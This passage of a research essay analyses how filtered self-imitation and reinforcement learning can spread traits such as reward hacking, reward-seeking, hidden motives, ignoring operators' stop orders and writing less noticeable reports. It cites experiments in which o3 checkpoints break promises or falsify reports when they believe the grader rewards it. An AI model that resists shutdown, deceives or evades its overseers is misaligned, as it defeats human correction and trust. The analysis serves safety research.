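The results differed for models that already hacked often. Training on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, although all three hacked more than after training with the prompt included. The experimenters don't think this mechanism explains why leading models hack today. Ordinary self-imitation avoids this mechanism because it uses the same prompt for sampling and training. The risk arises in methods that change the prompt between those steps, such as STaR, which deletes the hint from its training examples.

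A model can also pass on a tendency through data that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described this effect, again in a single round, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) summarize the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers give a teacher model a prompt stating that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. A filter removes every output that contains anything but numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining sequences, without the cat prompt, sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal. The effect generally requires the teacher and student to share a starting model or behave very similarly, as successive models in a self-imitation loop usually do.

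Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the procedure to ten rounds. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favor owls, then had these copies write number sequences. In each round, a fresh copy of the original model trained on the previous model's filtered numbers. The models trained to favor owls mentioned them in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. That share fell to 56 percent after one round and 21 percent after ten. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Restarting from the original weights and filtering out all words weakened the preference but did not remove it.

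The last models stopped mentioning owls when the team removed the system prompt used in training, but their activations were still shifted in the same direction as those of the owl-loving models. A test with a different prompt could therefore miss a trait that is still present. Two of the three chains started from models the team chose because many of their outputs passed the number filter, so other chains may lose the trait sooner.

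Nief and colleagues question how much this matters for ordinary training. They found the effect only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all the weights. Even with LoRA, its strength depended heavily on the number of added weights and on whether the training and testing prompts matched. Vo and colleagues also used LoRA, so their result may not apply to loops that train all the weights.

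If a trait doesn't affect whether outputs pass, exact filtering gives it no reason to grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven traits, including flattery, superstition and contempt for people, would grow over many rounds with no quality filter. They gave a model one of the traits, then repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the original on the latest model's outputs. The traits mostly stayed level or faded. In one set of experiments, where the models wrote documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. This usually happened with small samples, and the text became less coherent as the trait grew stronger.

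Traits grew reliably when each round used direct preference optimization and continued training the previous round's model. The training pairs always preferred the latest model's response to the original model's, so training reinforced any difference between the two models, including the trait. This growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights.

A judge's preferences can also influence a model through scores alone, even when they are unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write invented words or lists of numbers. The judge was usually a copy of the same starting model that had been made to favor a particular animal. The model being trained received only the judge's scores for its own outputs. After 80 training steps, the trained model's preferences had shifted detectably toward the judge's animal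 in 17 of 48 combinations of models, judges, tasks and animals.

The shifts were small, roughly a 7 percent change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. They arose because the judge's preference affected how it scored superficial features, such as words that shared letters with the animal's name. The earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, in which a classifier's confidence favored some classes, showed a similar unintended preference spreading over ten rounds. Kim and Choi used a single reinforcement learning run, so their result does not show whether the small shifts would add up over rounds of filtered imitation.

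### Curators who want the model to fail

Some filter errors may be deliberate. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's service. They use Ferbach and colleagues' K-choice model, but a fraction φ of the choices come from malicious users with their own reward v instead of the genuine users' reward r. When users choose among many candidates, the update rule implies that the average of e^r changes in one round by

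(1 − φ) · Var(e^r) / E[e^r] + φ · Cov(e^r, e^v) / E[e^v],

with all averages taken over the current model's outputs. The first term is the improvement from genuine choices and is never negative. The second depends on the covariance between the two groups' tastes. If malicious users tend to like what genuine users like, the model still improves. If they prefer what genuine users dislike, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first. Random mistakes that are unrelated to genuine preferences have zero covariance on average, so they slow the improvement without reversing it.

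The team tested this over repeated rounds on CIFAR-10. The simulated users ranked the ten classes, with airplanes first, and each image received a reward based on its class, from 10 for the best to 1 for the worst. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and trained on 25,000 selected with the help of a reward model. The attackers could reverse 20 percent of the users' pairwise preferences.

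| Preferences used for selection | Average reward after one round | Over further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 6.4 | Keeps rising; airplanes become more common |
| 20% reversed, chosen to do the most damage | 5.5 to 5.6 | Keeps falling; the least popular classes take over |

An even mix of the classes would score 5.5, so after one round the attack appears only to have canceled the improvement. The damage becomes clear later, as each new model starts from a worse mix of images. Reversing a random 20 percent of the labels did much less harm. The average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, and the generator still produced a reasonable share of the most popular classes. A fifth of the labels can have so much influence because the reward model generalizes from them, and a well-chosen reversal can change the scores of many other images.

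Adding real photographs to each training set limited the damage by pulling the generator back toward the original mix of classes, but it did not move the generator toward the images that genuine users preferred.

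## From predicting successful behavior to optimizing the filter

Many filters judge the result of a whole series of actions, such as a game, a coding session or a long chain of reasoning. A model can predict perfectly what successful agents do and still act badly in such a series. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) explains why, and proves that repeated training on the model's own successes removes the problem.

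### A predictor that expects to play badly

Their example is a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. The best strategy is therefore to pick a diamond every time.

Suppose a model has learned from players who pick at random. Players who start with a diamond pick the two more diamonds they need to win only 25 percent of the time, while players who start with a heart win 50 percent of the time, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond. A model that imitates the winners starts with a diamond a third of the time, less often than the random players did.

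Yet whenever this model does start with a diamond, it wins, because every winner who started that way picked two more. The model chooses its first card as if its later play would be as poor as the play in its data, although its later play is perfect. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence.

Further rounds correct it, because the model's own games replace those of the random players. Let π_k(a|s) be the chance that the model takes action a in situation s after k rounds. The next round multiplies it by the success rate of that action under the current policy, then rescales:

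π_{k+1}(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · P_k(success | s, a) / P_k(success | s).

Here P_k(success | s, a) is the chance of success if the model takes action a and then continues as it currently plays. The paper works out the first round of the card game, and applying the update again gives the others:

| Rounds | Chance of a first diamond | Win rate after a first diamond | Win rate after a first heart | Overall win rate |
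|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 25% | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 100% | 50% | 83% |
| 4 | 4/5 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 8/9 | 100% | 50% | 94% |

After one round of training, the model plays the best first card less often, though the card becomes common in later rounds. A developer who looked only at first moves after that first round would conclude that training had made the model worse, even though its win rate had nearly doubled.

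The earlier formula for exact filtering, p_0(x) · s(x)^k, gives the same numbers. Each sequence starts with probability 1/8. Three diamonds always pass, while each of the four heart sequences passes half the time, so after five rounds the odds of diamonds against hearts are 1 to 4/32, or 8 to 1. Each round that teaches the model to play well therefore also counts the same piece of evidence again.

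### Convergence to the best strategy

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the update leads to an optimal policy, one with the highest possible chance of success. The proof works backward from the last move. At that move, the chance of an action after k rounds is proportional to π_0(a) · P(success | a)^k, so the probability concentrates on the actions most likely to succeed as k grows. Once the last move is nearly optimal, the success rate of each action at the move before it approaches the best that action can achieve, and the same reasoning applies there.

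The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a fixed number of moves, and a pass-or-fail reward that depends only on the final situation and action. The starting policy must give every action some probability in every situation. Each round must reproduce the successful behavior exactly, which would take unlimited samples and a perfect fit.

The paper also claims that equally good actions keep their original odds. This is true of the last move, but it can fail for earlier ones. Suppose we change the card game so that a first heart always wins if the second card is a diamond. Either first card can now lead to a certain win, but the first round still shifts their odds from 1:1 to 1:2, because random players won more often after a heart. After that, both cards always win, so the odds stay at 1:2. Poor play in the original data can therefore permanently change the odds between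 equally good actions, even in an optimal policy.

A related failure involves information missing from the model's input. People often write about things they know from outside the text. If a model outputs a guess that Maxwell wrote a paper, the guess becomes part of the text, and the model then predicts what follows as if the guess had come from someone who knew. Ortega and colleagues named this an auto-suggestive delusion in 2021.

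Douglas and colleagues reproduced the effect with a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten positions of the secret code never change, and the last five are random. A small model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so in its data the lock opened as soon as the expert had set the last switches. When the model played, it had to guess those switches, but it still predicted that the lock would open.

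The team measured this overconfidence as the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the true chances of the lock opening. Fine-tuning on the model's own attempts reduced it from 1.39 to 0.18. A model that is certain of an event with a true chance of one in four would have a divergence of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The success rate at opening the lock barely changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. A model trained only on random play opened it 0.05 percent of the time.

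The second experiment used tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random. The team trained a 2.7-million-parameter model on all 255,168 possible games, each with a marker for the result. They then set the marker to a win, recorded 10,000 games in which the model moved first, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated this once. The table shows average scores in percent, with a draw counting as half a win.

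| Fine-tuning rounds | Moves first, marker set to win | Moves second, marker set to win | Moves first, no marker | Moves second, no marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.3 | 61.5 | 57.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 82.3 | 67.8 | 72.5 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 76.8 | 31.8 |

The "no marker" columns show how the model played when it wasn't asked to win. After retraining, it played fairly well when moving first, because its new data came from a player that was trying to win. The new data had no examples of moving second, and in that role the model still played well only when asked to win. Retraining can thus make pursuing a goal the default behavior when the developer previously had to state that goal, but perhaps only in situations like those in training.

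With the marker set to win, the measured incoherence for first moves fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees a decline only in the limit, so the rise doesn't contradict it. The padlock experiment also differs from self-imitation in that the team kept failed attempts and labeled them as failures instead of discarding them.

### When success depends on luck

Some methods go further in reusing failures. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr et al., 2025) studies three methods for training models to follow commands such as "reach this state in five steps." After every attempt, these methods record the state the model actually reached, then train the model on that attempt as a correct response to the command to reach that state.

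In a deterministic environment, where the same action always has the same effect, the analysis proves that this leads to optimal behavior. If the environment is close enough to deterministic, behavior is nearly optimal. In environments with more randomness, however, a tiny change in the environment can cause a jump in the model's success rate. The proofs assume finite environments and ignore errors from limited samples and imperfect fits.

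A small example shows how luck can mislead such a method. A delivery robot receives as many orders for a library as for a café. Road B always leads to the library. Road A has a faulty junction, so it leads to the library half the time and to the café the other half. At first the robot picks roads at random.

| Rounds | Chance of taking road B for library orders, failures relabeled | Same, failures discarded |
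|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 8/9 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 16/17 |

After one round, the robot always takes road A when sent to the café, since no other road goes there. Half of those trips end at the library by accident. Relabeling counts them as successful library deliveries by road A, and they gradually displace deliveries by road B, which never fails. If the developer instead discards every trip that missed its ordered destination, these accidents never enter the data, and the robot comes to use road B for library deliveries, as Douglas and colleagues' theorem predicts. Self-imitation normally discards failures, so it avoids this problem.

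### Is the retrained model still a predictor?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al.) describes a fine-tuned model as the pretrained predictor under a new condition. In the card game, this description remains accurate after any number of exact rounds. After five rounds, the model plays each sequence as often as it would occur among random players whose cards would have won five independent payouts in a row. This group is hypothetical, but the model's output distribution is still p_0 conditioned on those five wins. With enough rounds, only the best sequence meets the condition, so the conditioned predictor produces the same outputs as an optimizer of the filter.

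With exact filtering, "predictor" and "optimizer" are two ends of one scale, and the number of rounds determines where a model falls on it. The remaining disagreement is about what happens inside a trained network and what it would do in situations the filter never covered.

One reason to favor the predictor view is that pretraining builds far more structure than retraining changes. If p_0 already contains successful behavior, making that behavior more likely may require less change than building a new mechanism that pursues success. Wu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since their starting model could already solve nearly all the newly solved problems when it had 64 attempts. But the argument weakens over many rounds, as the outputs move toward behavior that was extremely rare in p_0.

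Shanahan and colleagues offer a related view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). As Douglas and colleagues summarize it, a language model resembles a simulator that can play many characters, and at any point its output is a weighted mixture of all the characters that fit the text so far. Just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, a model's outputs might serve a goal that belongs only to the character. On this view, filtering makes characters whose outputs pass more likely to appear, but a sufficiently different prompt could still bring back the others.

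The reply is that outputs in training can't show whether this is so, because two models with the same outputs may work differently inside. Geodesic, a research group, illustrates this with a toy model of reinforcement learning that contains three patterns of thought. One usually fails at the task. The other two, one motivated by helping and the other by reward, succeed equally often in training and behave differently only in new situations. Training reduces the pattern that fails, but the reward doesn't distinguish between the two that succeed. In the simulations, runs with different mixtures of these two had identical success rates throughout training and very different ones afterward.

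This reply challenges both sides, because neither good behavior during training nor an apparent attempt to pass the filter proves what the model intends. If a model would act the same way whether it had a goal or only simulated having one, the difference also doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to deploy it, since simulated sabotage does as much damage as intended sabotage.

### Three claims about optimizing the filter

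"The model optimizes the filter" can mean several things, each of which needs separate evidence. In the customer-complaint example, the model offers a refund 99 percent of the time after 20 exact rounds. Suppose it is then given information that the raters now reject refunds.

- **Its outputs concentrate on what passes.** Exact filtering guarantees this for the old raters. If the model has only acquired a habit, it will keep offering refunds until new rounds of filtering remove the habit.
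- **It tracks what the filter wants.** In this case the model changes its replies as soon as it learns of the new preferences, without further training.
- **It values passing.** Approval is then something the model would seek for its own sake, perhaps in ways that no rater intended, such as influencing who does the rating.

A model can concentrate on outputs that pass the filter without tracking what the filter accepts. If the filter is fixed, a model that follows a habit can pass just as often as one that thinks about the raters, so filtering doesn't favor thinking about them. Tracking becomes useful when what passes varies from task to task and the model can find clues about it, for example in a visible test file.

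A model that tracks the filter doesn't necessarily value passing it. The model might follow the raters' wishes because it predicts what approved replies look like, because it wants to help and trusts the raters, or because it wants to avoid the retraining that would follow failure.

### Evidence from successive versions of o3

The closest evidence on whether training makes models track the filter comes from reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested successive checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

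They changed these beliefs by fine-tuning the model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. Stating a false belief in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might not have believed it or might have recognized that it was being tested.

A single invented belief would be hard to interpret. If a model learns that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and then uses more of them, it might be pleasing the grader. It might also have concluded that users like them too, or simply have them on its mind. The team therefore set the grader against another authority:

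1. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops.
2. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies write programs, and the team compares how often they use list comprehensions.

The grader gap is the first copy's rate minus the second copy's. A habit of using list comprehensions, or a general preference for them, would affect both copies equally and cancel out. A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other authority.

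On three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little. This comparison tests whether later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing and using new beliefs of any kind.

The team also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete the work without it. The invented documents stated either that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of broken promises:

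| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as it did after training on documents that said completion was rewarded. The documents therefore mainly made it more honest, and did so only when they said that the grader was the one who wanted honesty. A second honesty test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

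The team checked the method on models with known dispositions. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to please. Another copy, which the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, had an average grader gap of 86 points for list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

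Cheating and reward-seeking are different. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn to mark difficult tests as skipped without considering what the grader will reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave well if it believes that good behavior earns the reward.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have been enough. In evaluations that target reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

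In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. The result for o3 may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model receives, how varied that training is, or how much the model already knows about graders. The failed replication doesn't undermine the measurements on o3, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable answers will produce the same trend.

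The o3 result may extend to self-imitation, which will also favor reasoning about the checker if that reasoning raises the chance of passing. But nobody has measured the grader gap over rounds of filtered imitation.

The experiment also does not settle the dispute about predictors. A predictor conditioned on the grader's approval would change its outputs in the same way when its beliefs about the grader changed, because different text would count as approved. The team's definition also deliberately covers both models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that pursue it to protect another aim. The large gap in the late checkpoint is therefore good evidence of tracking but little evidence about the model's values.

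### When reward-seeking spreads

Toy models can show under what conditions training would favor tracking. The basic arithmetic is the same as for any other trait. Suppose a fraction f of outputs includes reasoning about what the checker wants. These outputs pass at rate a, the rest pass at rate b, and the overall pass rate is Z. One exact round changes the trait's share by

f · (1 − f) · (a − b) / Z.

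This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which selection changes the average of a trait by the trait's covariance with fitness, divided by average fitness. The earlier rule for the growth of the pass rate is another case, with the pass probability as the trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In its simulations, traits become more common when they correlate with good actions and rarer when they correlate with bad ones, even though the reward never depends on the traits directly.

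Outputs that reason about the checker may lose their advantage as the model gets better at solving the problems. Suppose these outputs start at 1 percent of the total and pass 90 percent of the time, while the others pass 60 percent of the time. If each round uses new problems and these rates stay the same, the odds of an output having the trait grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, and the trait reaches half of all outputs in round 12. But if the other outputs pass at rates of 60, 75 and 85 percent in the first three rounds and 90 percent from then on, the trait's share stops growing at about 1.9 percent, because reward-seeking no longer makes an output more likely to pass.

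*Physics of RL* uses a toy model of reinforcement learning to study this race. Its main hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The intuition is that diversity slows the learning of task-specific tricks, since a trick for one kind of task may be useless for the next and the model must learn each one separately. Diversity doesn't slow reward-seeking, because training on every task can improve the model's habit of working out what earns reward.

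In that model, a greater variety of environments can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win by about the same factor. This assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. But skills such as arithmetic also carry over widely, and thinking about the grader takes time that a model could spend on the task.

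*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework called the Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning setups. They aim to give researchers a common way to test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about how traits spread.

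The prior matters most when reward-seeking has no advantage. Under exact self-imitation, the probabilities of two equally successful patterns keep their original ratio. Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between them. Geodesic shows this for a simple policy in which each action has an adjustable score. Training raises an action's score in proportion to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

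For example, suppose a model uses pattern A in 30 percent of its outputs and pattern B in 10 percent, both always earn a reward of 1, and the remaining outputs earn 0. The average reward is 0.4. Pattern A's score then rises by 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18 per unit of learning rate and pattern B's by only 0.06, so A's lead grows even though both patterns earn the same reward. By contrast, one exact round of self-imitation would produce a 75 to 25 split, keeping the original 3:1 ratio. When Geodesic trained on small batches, chance early in training could also determine which pattern came to dominate, much as it can in self-imitation with small samples.

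If these models are right, developers have a reason to shape a model's motives before they start optimizing for success. An initial tendency to help for the right reasons may persist or even grow as long as it succeeds as often as reward-seeking does. If reward-seeking passes the filter more often, that initial tendency may only delay the shift toward reward-seeking. An anchor to p_0 can lengthen the delay, but Cohen and colleagues' warning about limits defined relative to an imperfect predictor still applies.

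Selection could also work against hidden motives. Geodesic suggests that a schemer, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, might sometimes defect during training and so get slightly less reward than a sincere model. In exact filtering, if outputs with the hidden motive passed 98 percent as often as sincere ones, their ratio to sincere outputs would halve about every 34 rounds. This pressure is weak, and it disappears if the motive never affects whether an output passes.

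### Why interrupted runs matter

Resistance to shutdown can arise without reward-seeking if the filter passes only finished work. Suppose a model carries out 10,000 long coding tasks, and operators send a stop order in 2,000 of them. The model obeys 1,980 orders and ignores 20. Obeying leaves the task unfinished, so those runs never pass the filter. If 80 percent of finished tasks pass, the training set contains 6,400 runs without a stop order, 16 in which the model ignored one, and none in which it obeyed.

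A model that fitted these successful runs exactly would ignore every stop order after a single round, because every run that received a stop order and still finished had ignored it. The model would not need to value its own survival or even track the filter. A real network would probably change much less after 16 examples among more than 6,000, especially if it restarts from weights that favor obedience. But nothing in the data would reinforce obeying, and each further round would push the model further toward ignoring stop orders.

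Selection can also favor behavior that makes stop orders less likely. In this second example, suppose every model obeys all stop orders, and ordinary runs receive one 20 percent of the time. Runs in which the model gives operators less to notice, perhaps by writing shorter progress reports, receive one only 5 percent of the time. Uninterrupted runs of both kinds pass 80 percent of the time. The table shows what share of each kind enters training, depending on what the developer does with interrupted runs.

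| Interrupted runs | Ordinary runs kept | Less noticeable runs kept | Change in the odds of less noticeable behavior per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard all | 64% | 76% | × 1.19 |
| Keep 80% | 80% | 80% | × 1.00 |
| Keep all | 84% | 81% | × 0.96 |

If the developer discards all interrupted runs, the less noticeable behavior grows from 1 percent of runs to half in 27 rounds. The pressure toward this behavior disappears if interrupted runs keep their original share of the training data, which means retaining them at the same 80 percent rate as the other runs. Retaining all of them would make the model slightly more likely to attract interruptions.

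In the first example, the same rule would keep 1,584 runs in which the model obeyed and the 16 in which it didn't, so the ratio would stay at 99 to 1. To make obedience more common than that, the filter would also have to reject every run in which the model ignores a stop order.

The rule is harder to apply when operators interrupt runs for good reasons. They will mostly stop runs that are going wrong, and training on those runs would teach the model to repeat the mistakes. A developer could train only on the model's response to the order to stop, which would preserve obedience without copying the earlier mistakes. But the actions before an interruption would again be excluded from training, so behavior that avoids attention would regain its advantage.

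How far such avoidance spreads beyond the training tasks depends on what the model has learned. A narrow habit of finishing coding tasks may never appear elsewhere. A model that acts on what it thinks its grader wants might obey as soon as it believes the grader rewards obedience, just as the late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promises when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues note that a model that seeks approval only to protect some other aim has no reason to keep seeking it once its graders can no longer affect that aim. After training on corrected data, such a model might accept every stop order during training and still refuse one that arrives when nobody can retrain it.
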